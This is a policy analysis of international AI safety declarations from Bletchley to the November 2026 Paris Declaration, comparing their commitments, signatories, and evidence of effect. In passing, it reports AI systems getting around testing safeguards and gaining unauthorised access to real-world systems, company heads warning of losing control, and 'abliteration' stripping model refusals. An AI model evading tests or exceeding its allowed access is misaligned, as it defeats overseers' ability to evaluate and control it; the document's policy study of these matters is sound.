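The later declarations look like a retreat to people chiefly concerned about catastrophic risk. But the Bletchley agenda gave little to do to a government whose universities cannot afford enough computing power to train a small model, and the later texts at least address problems that its ministries face every day. These texts give developing countries' concerns more space, but their promises are as loose as Bletchley's. The New Delhi declaration, for example, does not guarantee anyone computing time.

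### The Call: requests to companies, governments and the UN

In September 2026, seven months after New Delhi, leaders returned to frontier risk in the Call. They referred to capable AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The President of Finland published the text, which is about 250 words long and contains three numbered requests.

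The first request is for companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including independent evaluation and "mandatory pre-deployment testing" (testing a model before releasing it), and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.

It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. A company can require tests of its own staff, but it can also drop the rule when a competitor is about to release a better model. Only a government or another outside authority can prevent that, and the leaders did not ask governments to pass a law requiring the tests. They may have assumed that national law would follow, or they may have chosen wording that signatories with no plans for a law could accept. The Call can therefore be read as either the strongest demand in any of these texts or a request for better company policies.

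The second request is for governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and "ensure" that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. "Ensure" is a demanding verb, and this is the Call's clearest statement of what poorer countries should receive, but it does not identify who should provide the money, the experts or the access to models. Most of the signatories are national leaders, so they are partly making this request of themselves. None of the other declarations gives regional organisations a task of their own.

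The third request is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Verification would mean checking that developers or states are keeping their agreements.

Such an institution would need several things that do not exist yet. For it to call a meeting whenever a model could carry out a serious cyberattack without human help, for example, states would first have to agree on what counts as a serious attack and how to test for that ability. Developers would then have to run the test, or let someone else run it, and report the result before the model was widely available. The institution would also need the authority to call the meeting. The leaders proposed only a power to call meetings, so the states attending would not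 have to stop the model's release.

The first step in that sequence is close to what the Seoul ministers had hoped to propose by February 2025. The Call mentions thresholds again but doesn't define one or set a new date. Its request to "explore" an institution is also easy to satisfy, since a government could commission a study and conclude that the idea was premature.

### The Paris Declaration: shared promises and separate duties

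The Paris Declaration of November 2026 refers to the Call in its introduction as one of the efforts that prepared the way for it. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories make their own promises, using stronger verbs than governments had used at any of the summits. The promises come under three headings: evaluation, accountability, and sharing information about incidents.

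Policy makers, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control. It would also let institutes compare results. At present, two institutes can test the same model's ability to help with a cyberattack and reach different conclusions because they set it different tasks or give it different tools.

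The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools, stress test results, and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly. The declaration does not define "non-sensitive", so whoever did the evaluation apparently decides what to leave out. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report on how a model helped to design a pathogen could be dangerous, but a developer might be tempted to label an embarrassing result as sensitive.

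On accountability, the declaration asks national authorities to oversee the promised "strict compliance" with safety standards, with help from independent evaluators. It does not use the word "mandatory". A national authority could make testing before release compulsory by including it in the standards, but the declaration does not require this.

The wording on liability is weaker. Policy makers "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The stated aims are to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty for their economic development. A clear rule helps both groups understand their legal position, but the two aims can conflict when a government decides how much a company must pay or whether victims must prove that the company was careless. The declaration leaves these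 choices to each country.

Developers separately commit to disclosing the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. They also commit to supporting evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate", and in line with existing practices. A developer that now gives evaluators a week with a model could argue that it already does enough.

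The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to building mechanisms that can stop a model's operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. Internal use matters because a model can cause harm inside a company before any customer has access to it. The phrase "within their control" limits the promise, because a company that has released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot switch off the copies running on other people's computers. For these models, developers only acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which alters a model's internal workings so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

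Developers also promise to work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight, which is a weaker commitment than promising to have one. They recognise the importance of monitoring new capabilities in real time and protecting their own researchers when they report problems.

Under the third heading, all three groups commit to information sharing, reporting and early-warning systems. In the details, however, the signatories only recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and early signs of serious harm. They do not set a time limit for reports or say who must receive them. In the last item, policy makers alone commit outright to whistleblower channels, so it is easier to tell who has failed to deliver than with most of the other promises.

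The declaration sets no deadlines, although in its introductory passage the signatories agree on the urgency of "tangible and immediate results". The word "verification", which is missing from the Canadian copy, appears only in that passage. None of the three commitments assigns anyone to verify what governments do. Stanciuc also pointed out that the signatories have no shared limits on acceptable risk, so the thresholds first planned in Seoul are missing here too.

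The Paris Declaration uses firmer verbs and sets out more detailed duties than the Call, but its institutions are less ambitious. The Call proposed an international institution with the power to convene states, while the Declaration includes only a possible "cooperation mechanism" without that power. This may be partly because the Declaration's wording had to be acceptable to the companies and to France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had not signed the Call in September. A text that all of them could sign probably had to leave out some of what the Call's signatories wanted.

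### The texts compared

| Text | Who must act | Strongest verbs for governments | What they promise or request | By when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Governments, with encouragement to companies | "Resolve" | Cooperate on frontier risk, support research, develop national policies | No deadline | Nobody |
| Seoul Declaration and annex | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | "Support", "aim", "intend" | Expand safety institutes, cooperate on safety science | No deadline | Nobody, though leaders "intend" to report progress |
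| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers, often with companies and researchers | "Committed" on access and education, "resolve" on scientific reports, "plan" on thresholds | Propose risk thresholds, share test data, widen access to AI | Threshold proposals before February 2025 | Nobody |
| Paris Statement | Participants, with founding members running the platform | "Reaffirmed their commitment" | Support public-interest AI, study effects on jobs, start the UN dialogue and panel | No deadline | Nobody |
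| New Delhi Declaration | Endorsers, if they choose | "Remain committed" to general aims, "take note" of most initiatives | Seven pillars with voluntary initiatives | No deadline | Nobody |
| The Call | Companies, governments and regional organisations, UN members | "Call for" | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, a possible international institution | "Now", but no deadline | The possible institution |
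| Paris Declaration | Policy makers, developers and researchers, often together as "we" | "Commit", "agree" | Common evaluation framework, published findings, safety standards, incident sharing, whistleblower channels | No deadline | National authorities and independent evaluators check developers, nobody checks governments |

The last two columns are the emptiest. Between 2023 and 2026, governments became more willing to write "commit", but they rarely set a date or agreed to have their compliance checked. They could have done both in a political commitment, without a treaty. For instance, each Paris signatory could have promised to open a whistleblower channel by 30 June 2027 and to publish each year the number of reports it received. Any journalist could then check whether a government had kept its promise.

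### Promises for countries without a frontier developer

A country can keep many of these promises without having a frontier developer. Sierra Leone can set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as it committed to do in Paris. Staff at a local bank or phone company that relies on a frontier model might use it, as might people who label data or check a model's answers for a foreign developer, though engineers at a frontier laboratory are unlikely to. A small country can also keep most of the promises on education, skills and access from Seoul and New Delhi, where the main obstacle is money.

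The Paris signatories wrote of safety standards being "established or recognized", so Sierra Leone's authorities do not have to write their own technical standards. They could recognise British or European ones and require any company selling AI services to the government to meet them. This would give the standards some force through public contracts, even if the country had no general AI law.

A small country can take part in evaluation too, at least after a model's release. Its researchers can question a model through the interface customers use, or download an open-weight model and test it on their own computers. They could test, for example, whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Krio, the most widely spoken language in Sierra Leone. The Seoul ministers recognised the need for testing methods that account for cultural and linguistic diversity, and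 local researchers are well placed to supply them. If the government published the non-sensitive results in the common format, it would fully keep its Paris promise. The Call's request for access to "scientific capacity" would matter most here, because the government would need trained staff and computing power.

A government can only partly keep its promises on incidents and liability on its own. A ministry can collect reports of harm in its own country and share them with other governments, but it may never learn of a failure in a foreign laboratory unless the developer or that laboratory's government shares the information. Parliament can make AI companies liable for damage to people at home, but if a company has no office or assets in the country, victims may have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Common rules on cross-border damage would help them, but the Paris signatories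 have so far only recognised the need for clear rules.

A government with no developer under its authority cannot keep other promises, such as inspecting a training run, making sure that a shutdown mechanism works, or insisting on tests before a model's first release in another country. It could ban untested models from its own market, but if that market is small, the developer would lose little revenue and local users would lose the service. The members of a regional organisation would have more bargaining power if they all required testing.

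Such a government cannot easily break these promises either, because it has no company at home that would test them. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that it would regulate a powerful domestic industry if it had one. It mainly hopes to gain from others keeping their promises. Whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which signed in Paris although the US government did not, keep theirs depends on the companies themselves and on American law. Google and Meta have not signed, so Sierra Leone lacks even a political promise from them that they can shut their models down.

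## How governments decide to join, refuse or join late

A government can join an AI declaration within days, because the decision usually rests with a few ministers and officials. *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (Digi.no, 16 September 2026) reported that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was in close contact with colleagues abroad about how to respond to warnings from the heads of three large American AI companies. Støre remarked that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products. Five days after the article appeared, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call with 22 signatures.

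Asked on the radio what an international AI appeal changes, Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, more or less conceded that it changes little, according to *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026). He answered that Norway still had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it has, because a few companies in a few countries lead the research. Norway cannot regulate a laboratory in California, but it can sign a declaration, which requires very little of it.

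### From a draft to a name on the list

The host of a summit normally writes the first draft and sends it to the governments it has invited. Their officials comment, and the host revises the draft and may circulate it again. Inside each government, the ministry responsible for digital policy usually judges the substance, while lawyers at the foreign ministry look for wording that could create a legal duty. Trade, defence or justice ministries may object to particular sentences. Once the ministries agree, a minister or the head of government approves the text, and an embassy or ministry tells the host to add the country's name.

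Governments make most of these decisions out of public view, but the EU left a partial record for the New Delhi Declaration. On 10 February 2026, eleven days before the summit adopted the text, the secretariat of the Council of the EU sent a "revised" draft to its Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, a group of officials from the 27 member states. The cover is marked "LIMITE", which restricts distribution. The wording was nearly final, but the number of participating countries was blank and the endorsers were listed as "A", "B" and "C".

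The document does not record who approved the text for the EU, but a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice helps show whose approval was needed. The Court annulled the European Commission's decision to sign an arrangement with Switzerland without the Council's approval. It held that whether to sign was a policy choice for the Council, even though the arrangement created no legal duties. So the member states were entitled, through the Council, to a say on the New Delhi draft.

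A government that dislikes a sentence in a draft can press the host to change it. It can also endorse the text and publish its own interpretation of the sentence, delay its decision, or decline to endorse. Pressing for changes works only while the draft is open, and a government that first sees the text a week before the summit may find that the host is unwilling to make more changes after handling requests from larger countries.

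Parliament usually has no vote at any of these stages. Constitutions tend to give parliaments a say over treaties, statutes and budgets, and a declaration is none of these. In the United Kingdom, a 2010 act lets Parliament object to a treaty before ratification, but it does not cover political commitments. The US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. Since 2023 the State Department has also had to send Congress some of the more important non-binding texts, but Congress does not vote on them. Because they don't have to wait for a vote, leaders can react to events in a week. As a result, the members of parliament who would later have to pass a law or fund a testing institute may learn of the promise from the news.

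### Attending, endorsing and signing

Hosts have used at least three ways of putting a country on a list, and they show different degrees of support.

| Text | How countries appear | Does the list name a person? | Can others join later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | As countries "represented" at the meeting | No | The text has no provision for it |
| New Delhi Declaration | As endorsers | No | Yes, three did within days |
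| The Call | Through a leader or minister | Yes | Yes, the text invites other leaders |
| Paris Declaration | As countries whose heads of state or government signed | No | Yes, according to the Canadian copy |

The Bletchley Declaration has no signature block. It lists the countries represented at the summit, which newspapers described as 28 signatories. A government joined by sending a delegation and letting the host publish the text in its name, which is the weakest of the three forms of joining. A country would be listed even if its minister had gone mainly to meet the American delegation.

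A government can endorse a declaration by notice without having sent anyone to the meeting, but it has to decide separately to tell the host that it supports the text.

Individuals signed the Call. The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland gives their names and offices, such as William Ruto, President of Kenya. Not all of them run their governments. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, and the list does not mention the EU itself. A personal signature is good evidence that the matter reached the top of a government, but a successor may find it easier to disown as a previous leader's appeal. The Dutch government reduced that risk a little by publishing the Call as a government document the next day, as Stanciuc reported.

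The Paris Declaration falls between the last two forms. The Government of the Netherlands describes the signatories as heads of state, heads of government and chief executives, but lists only countries and companies.

Not everyone who took part in the Paris talks signed. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that about 50 participants joined in person or online, including heads of government, leaders of AI laboratories and researchers. The Dutch list has 18 names. The gap does not measure refusals, because some participants were individuals who had no government or company to sign for. But the United States, at least, took part without signing.

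### Joining late and leaving

Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed the New Delhi Declaration after the summit had ended. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the number of endorsers rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later. Its headline is slightly wrong to call them all nations, because the total includes international organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU, a total of 90. That would match the 91 if one other organisation had also endorsed.

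None of the three governments seems to have explained the delay. Most likely, their delegations needed a few days to bring the text home and get a minister's approval. Waiting also has a political advantage, since a late endorser can see who else has joined, but it must accept the text as it stands. Costa Rica, for example, could not have asked India in late February to restore a sentence on frontier risk.

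The Paris list grew even faster, from six governments to nine overnight. But joining late makes little sense for a list of attendees like Bletchley's, because a country that was not represented there in 2023 cannot change that later. Newcomers could instead join the series by endorsing the next text. Mexico and New Zealand are not on the Bletchley list, but both endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul six months later.

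No law stops a government from withdrawing. The declarations have no notice period or exit clause, so a government only has to announce that it no longer supports the text. Brazil did this with another non-binding agreement, the UN's Global Compact for Migration. It endorsed the compact in December 2018, left in January 2019 under a new president, and returned in 2023 under the next one. Leaving publicly attracts attention, however, and a government that has lost interest can do nothing instead. The administration that took office in Washington in January 2025 revoked its predecessor's executive order on AI safety on its first day, but the United States is still on the Bletchley list.

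A name missing from one copy of a declaration does not prove that the signatory withdrew. Besides governments and companies, the Canadian Prime Minister's copy of the Paris Declaration lists four civil-society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Dutch copy has no civil-society section, but the Dutch foreign ministry may have left it out.

### Refusals and the reasons for them

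A country can be absent from a declaration's list of signatories because it objected to the text, because it had not finished deciding, or because nobody asked it to sign. Only the first is a refusal, and outsiders often cannot tell which reason applies.

China did not join the Seoul Declaration of May 2024. The leaders' text came from the same small group as the Bletchley talks on testing, which never included China. China's absence from the 27 countries listed on the ministers' statement the next day is more informative, because South Korea's presidential office had said that China would send a representative to that meeting. Beijing appears to have given no public reason. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, China opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI development, which could describe a statement drawn up largely by American allies.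 But China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after publishing the initiative, so this principle did not keep it out of everything the British and Americans organised.

When the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris Statement in February 2025, a government spokesperson said that it agreed with much of the text but thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The United States' reasons for not signing have to be inferred. Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, but he was discussing AI policy in general, not the wording of the statement.

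Britain refused on the same day as the United States, which made some critics think it was following the Americans and that its stated reasons were an excuse. The two governments' later decisions help somewhat in judging the reasons they gave. Both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, as did the rest of the G7, according to Global Government Forum. The American endorsement fits Vance's speech well, since the New Delhi text favours voluntary measures led by industry and leaves out risk altogether. The British endorsement fits Britain's explanation badly, because the New Delhi text contains even less on national security than the one Britain had refused. Then, in November 2026, the United Kingdom signed the Paris Declaration, which deals with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, without the United States. Britain's concern about national security was probably genuine, but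 it evidently did not require every text it signed to address that concern.

Seven of the larger AI powers had not signed the Call when it was published. Stanciuc names the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* adds South Korea. The magazine also cautions that not signing a declaration is different from opposing its principle. The text may have been put together in under a week, so some of the seven may not have had time to approve it.

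The United States had the clearest objection on record. A year earlier, its delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, and the Call's third request is for UN members to explore creating such a body. France, Japan and the United Kingdom are very unlikely to have objected to every international text on frontier risk, because all three signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later. China and India have each led their own AI initiatives and may each have seen little reason to join a Nordic one, but this is a guess.

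Several of the absent governments are willing to sign other kinds of AI declarations. The United States, the United Kingdom, India, Japan, South Korea and five other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of that technology. Thirty-six countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunities at a summit in Washington on AI supply chains, according to *UAE joins global AI initiative at Washington summit* (Dubai Eye 103.8). The United States evidently objects to international oversight of AI models, not to AI declarations as such.

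### France and the Call, the Emirates and Paris

France did not sign the Call at its launch, though accounts differ. The Finnish president's list and the one from the Norwegian prime minister's office, which Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reproduce, name the same 22 people, none of them French. A day later, Stanciuc still listed France among the absent countries. On 23 September, Le Monde Informatique reported that Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, had not commented.

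The confusion may come from the Élysée's title for the November declaration, because a report that President Emmanuel Macron backed "the call" could refer to either text. Macron's views could also mislead readers, because on 25 September, four days after the launch, he argued for an "international organisation" for AI, according to Noovo Info's *IA* (2026), which is close to the boldest idea in the Call. France therefore probably did not join at the launch for some reason other than the Call's content, perhaps because it was preparing its own text. It could have endorsed the Call later, since the list remained open, but the lists from the launch do not support the claim that it joined at the start.

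The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, signed so many texts that they are easy to mix up. Its foreign minister signed the Call in September. In Paris in November, it joined dozens of countries in signing a French declaration on protecting children from AI. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported this on the day the Dutch government published its list for the Paris Declaration, which does not include the UAE. Readers who don't know that there were two French declarations could mistake the one in the headline for the Paris Declaration. The UAE also signed the San Francisco Declaration and the Washington statement, so by mid-November it had signed American, Nordic and French initiatives, including one whose main proposal the United States opposes.

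### Does a long list require a weak text?

Many diplomats would expect a trade-off between how many governments join a declaration and how much it demands of them. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called a version of this the law of the least ambitious programme. Applied to AI declarations, the argument runs:

1. Nobody can force a government to endorse a declaration, so each government can withhold its name if it dislikes the text.
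2. Governments want different things, so each additional government is likely to bring another objection.
3. They object mostly to precise and demanding wording, because vague wording costs them nothing.
4. A host that wants more names removes or softens whatever the missing governments object to.
5. Therefore, the more governments a host wants, the weaker the text will be.

The texts of 2026 seem at first to support this. The New Delhi Declaration has 91 endorsers, who mostly "take note" of voluntary initiatives. In the Call, about 21 countries ask for mandatory testing. Nine governments had joined the Paris Declaration after a day, and in it they "commit" and "agree".

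Three texts are a small sample, and a text's strength does not consistently fall as more countries join. The Call has more than twice as many countries as the Paris Declaration but proposes a stronger institution. The companies' part in the Paris text may also have softened it, regardless of how many governments joined. In Seoul, ten countries adopted the mild leaders' declaration, while 27 endorsed the stronger ministers' statement, which included a plan for risk thresholds.

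The third premise is the most doubtful. Britain refused to sign the Paris Statement partly because it did not address security enough, so a host can lose a signatory by demanding too little. Britain and the United States wanted opposite changes. A weaker text would have satisfied only the United States, and a stronger one would presumably have moved even further from the American position.

The second premise exaggerates how much the number of governments matters. Which governments the host wants matters more, because once a text is acceptable to both the United States and China, the fiftieth or sixtieth government will seldom have a new objection. Støre and Stubb rejected the fourth premise in practice by publishing the Call without waiting for any of the largest AI powers.

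Late endorsement weakens the argument further. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala made the New Delhi list longer without changing a word of the text. If 50 more governments joined the Paris Declaration next year, it would have broad support as well as fairly firm promises. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals grew this way. About two dozen countries signed it in 1987, every UN member has since joined, and the parties have tightened the limits several times. But the protocol gave governments reasons to join, with a fund for developing countries and restrictions on trade with countries outside it. None of the AI declarations has either. Without such reasons, the governments most likely to join a firm text late are those with no frontier developer, because most of the promises would require little of them. The longer list might still not include the countries where companies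 build the models.

So the trade-off matters for a host that needs particular powerful governments to join from the first day, but much less for one that can publish the declaration first and recruit governments later.

Hosts can also put some commitments in a separate text. At New Delhi, India announced two voluntary commitments for AI companies and other organisations, separate from the declaration, according to Global Government Forum. Under one, participants would produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity. Under the other, they would build datasets and tests for languages and cultures that current evaluations neglect. Both are more concrete than most of the declaration, and India did not need the declaration's 91 endorsers to agree to them.

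### The British plan for the G20

The United Kingdom intends to seek an agreement that is both broad and substantive. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the aim of brokering a global AI agreement during the British presidency of the G20 in the week of the Call's launch, as Stanciuc reported. After the November meeting in Paris, the British government said it wanted to take international standards for AI to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

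The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It is an attractive forum because all seven of the powers missing from the Call are members. But it works by consensus, so a host cannot publish first and recruit later, and the trade-off applies fully. Unless Washington changes its position, a consensus agreement would probably resemble the New Delhi Declaration. Britain could instead gather a smaller group of willing members around a firmer text, as France did in Paris. At least eight of the 19 countries have signed the Call, the Paris Declaration or both: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The United States and China have signed neither, and Britain would need their consent to issue an agreement in the G20's name.

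## Whether endorsement changes what governments do

Endorsing AI declarations has probably changed a few things that governments do together, such as testing models and reviewing the science. There is much less evidence that it has changed what any government does at home. Most of the governments that acted on AI safety after the first summit had started before it, so their later actions are weak evidence that endorsement had an effect.

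### Compliance, implementation and effect

A government complies with a promise when its behaviour matches what it promised. It implements the promise by taking practical steps, such as opening an office or passing a statute. The promise has an effect only if the government does something it would not otherwise have done.

Whether a government complied with a declaration is a separate question from whether the declaration changed what it did. Suppose a government decides in June to open an AI testing office, endorses a declaration supporting such offices in November, and opens the office the next spring. It has complied, but the declaration had no effect because the government had already decided. Suppose another government endorses a declaration that commits it to hiring 20 testers, and it hires ten. If it would otherwise have hired none, the declaration led to ten hires even though the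 government broke its promise.

Political scientists studied this problem in treaties long before the first AI declaration. According to *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2010), states enter agreements cautiously and often negotiate "shallow" ones that mostly confirm what they already do, which keeps violations rare. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally comply with their agreements with little enforcement. They argued that this does not make enforcement unnecessary, because the states chose which promises to make and often chose easy ones.

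The same suspicion applies even more strongly to AI declarations, which take almost no effort to join and which hosts draft to be acceptable. Some researchers have concluded that compliance is not worth measuring, which Putnam (2019), in *Resurrecting Compliance*, calls an over-correction that makes it harder to see how law affects behaviour. This seems right for declarations too, because researchers need to check whether Norway has a whistleblower channel for AI before they can ask whether the Paris Declaration caused Norway to open it.

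### What a fair test needs

To show that an endorsement had an effect, a researcher would need:

1. a promise specific enough that a government could fail to keep it
2. a date by which the government should have kept it
3. a comparison with similar governments that did not endorse the declaration
4. a record of what the government had planned before it signed

The promise of whistleblower channels in the Paris Declaration of November 2026 would be a good test of whether endorsement changes what governments do. It has no deadline, so a researcher would have to choose a reasonable one, such as November 2028. Finland, France and the Netherlands would be weak test cases because the EU's whistleblower directive already requires reporting channels there. Sierra Leone would be a better one. The researcher could compare it with Ghana and Liberia, which were not among the first nine signatories, and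 then check whether Sierra Leone had planned such a channel before the declaration.

Even a clear difference between Sierra Leone and its neighbours would leave some doubt about whether signing caused it, since a government keen enough to sign might have acted anyway. Nine signatories are also too few for a statistical comparison. The best evidence would probably be a cabinet paper or budget request in which an official cited the promise made in Paris to justify the channel.

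No AI declaration since 2023 has passed a test like this. The available evidence covers institutions, joint products and national policies, and it is uneven.

### Safety institutes and the first summit

The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada all set up AI safety institutes within about a year of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and no government had one before that month. This timing makes the institutes look at first like the summits' main achievement.

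But the British prime minister announced the first institute on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened, and built it out of a government task force set up earlier that year. *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) recounts that the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, used the summit to announce a separate institute within the US standards agency. Neither government can have been carrying out the summit's declaration, because Britain had not yet endorsed it and the United States had at most just done so.

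The meeting may still have mattered. Ministers like to have something to announce at a summit, and a fixed date can prompt a government to complete a half-finished plan. But that effect would come from the summit, so a country that endorsed the text by email a month later would not experience it.

The leaders' statement at Seoul in May 2024 is a slightly better test because it formally supported creating and expanding institutes. Canada, which endorsed it, had announced funding for its own institute the month before. India, which was not part of the leaders' group, announced an institute in January 2025. India had endorsed the ministers' statement at Seoul, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that institutes were spreading for reasons other than the leaders' text. Governments wanted to know what the new models could do, and Britain's institute gave them an example to follow.

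### The network of institutes

The institutes' international network is harder to explain without the summits. Raimondo launched it at the Seoul summit, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a briefing by the Washington think tank CSIS. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

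Endorsing the leaders' text was neither necessary nor sufficient for membership. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement of Intent on cooperation between institutes, and CSIS describes them as potential members at the launch, but neither became an initial member in its own right. Kenya joined without having signed that statement, although it had endorsed the ministers' text issued the next day. Australia joined a year before it announced its own institute.

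KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported that Kenya was the network's first and only African member. Philip Thigo, Kenya's Special Envoy for Technology, represented the country.

The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reproduces the members' founding statement, another non-binding text that repeatedly uses "intend" and "plan". The members said they would work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government said the change reflected the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also dropped the word "safety", which the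 Trump administration had already removed from the name of the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. Two months later, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for good measurement science. This is more self-interested than the founding statement, but it may explain why the United States stayed, since a technical body that helps American companies by making tests comparable is easier for Washington to support than a safety pact.

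The network has produced guidance that evaluators can use. When its members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first joint guide to best practice for independent evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the guide. The guide covers how to define what a test is for, choose benchmarks, and keep settings and scoring consistent so that others can compare the results. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a weak prompt does not make a dangerous model look harmless.

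Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024, before the network existed, to test models together, so the largest institutes would probably have compared methods in pairs even without the network. A common guide that Kenya and Singapore also contributed to seems much less likely without it. I count the guide as a real effect of the summit process, but a small one, because it took 20 months and the network still had its original ten members in July 2026.

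The Paris signatories recognised that the network can help governments around the world compare evaluations and use the results, according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom are members, and Finland and the Netherlands are represented through the EU. Bahrain, Norway and Sierra Leone are not represented.

Later assessments of the Paris promises on evaluation will have to account for what the network was already doing. AISI reported in July that the members would agree on further best practices, particularly for AI agents. The Canadian institute had also argued for publishing as much as possible about evaluations while withholding details that could help an attacker, which is close to what the Paris signatories promised four months later. A second guide in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the declaration worked,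 and a seat for Sierra Leone would be stronger evidence.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to passing the test. Governments at Bletchley backed a scientific review of advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wanted it in time for the next summit. An interim version appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before that year's summit.

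The promise was specific and had a date, and no government seems to have been planning such a review on its own. Because the review is a joint product, endorsers can't be compared with non-endorsers, but it is difficult to see who else would have commissioned it. The Seoul ministers later "resolved" to advance further reports, and have done so.

However, this is another case in which the summit meeting had more effect than the declaration. The commission for the report came from the summit chair. The Bletchley Declaration only supported a network of research on frontier AI safety, and a government could have endorsed all of it without helping to produce a report.

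The Report reviews evidence on what models can do, what could go wrong and how developers might reduce the risks. It does not recommend policies. It gives a minister in Chile or Rwanda a summary of research that the ministry could not have assembled itself, and the minister is free not to act on it.

Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, argued that the credibility of the summit series depended on keeping the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* asked for progress updates on the Report, the network and the companies' safety frameworks. Governments were responsible for the Report and the network, and both still exist. Each had a named group assigned to produce something, but the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds had no such group.

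### Six endorsers since Bletchley

At Bletchley, all the endorsers made the same loose promises on cooperation, research and national policy. The table compares what six of them have done since with what they had started before.

| Endorser | Since Bletchley | Already under way |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Runs a large testing institute and coordinates the network, but had not passed its promised frontier AI law by mid-2025 | Announced the institute six days before the summit |
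| China | Published an AI safety framework in 2024 and added loss of control as a governance concern in 2025 | Required security assessments for many public AI services from August 2023 |
| Australia | Joined the network in 2024 and announced an institute in November 2025 | Had a programme on responsible AI |
| Singapore | Set up an institute, joined the network and published work on testing whole AI systems | Launched AI Verify, a testing toolkit, in 2022 |
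| Kenya | Joined the network in 2024 and published a national AI strategy in 2025 | Had a government task force report on AI from 2019 |
| Nigeria | Four consolidated AI bills passed their second reading in December 2024, but it has not joined the network | Began work on a national AI strategy in August 2023 |

None of the six has clearly broken its Bletchley promises, mainly because the declaration left the choice of policy to each country. For example, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that the UK government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most advanced models but had not done so at the time of writing. The government had therefore broken, or at least delayed, a promise to British voters, but it had not breached the Bletchley Declaration.

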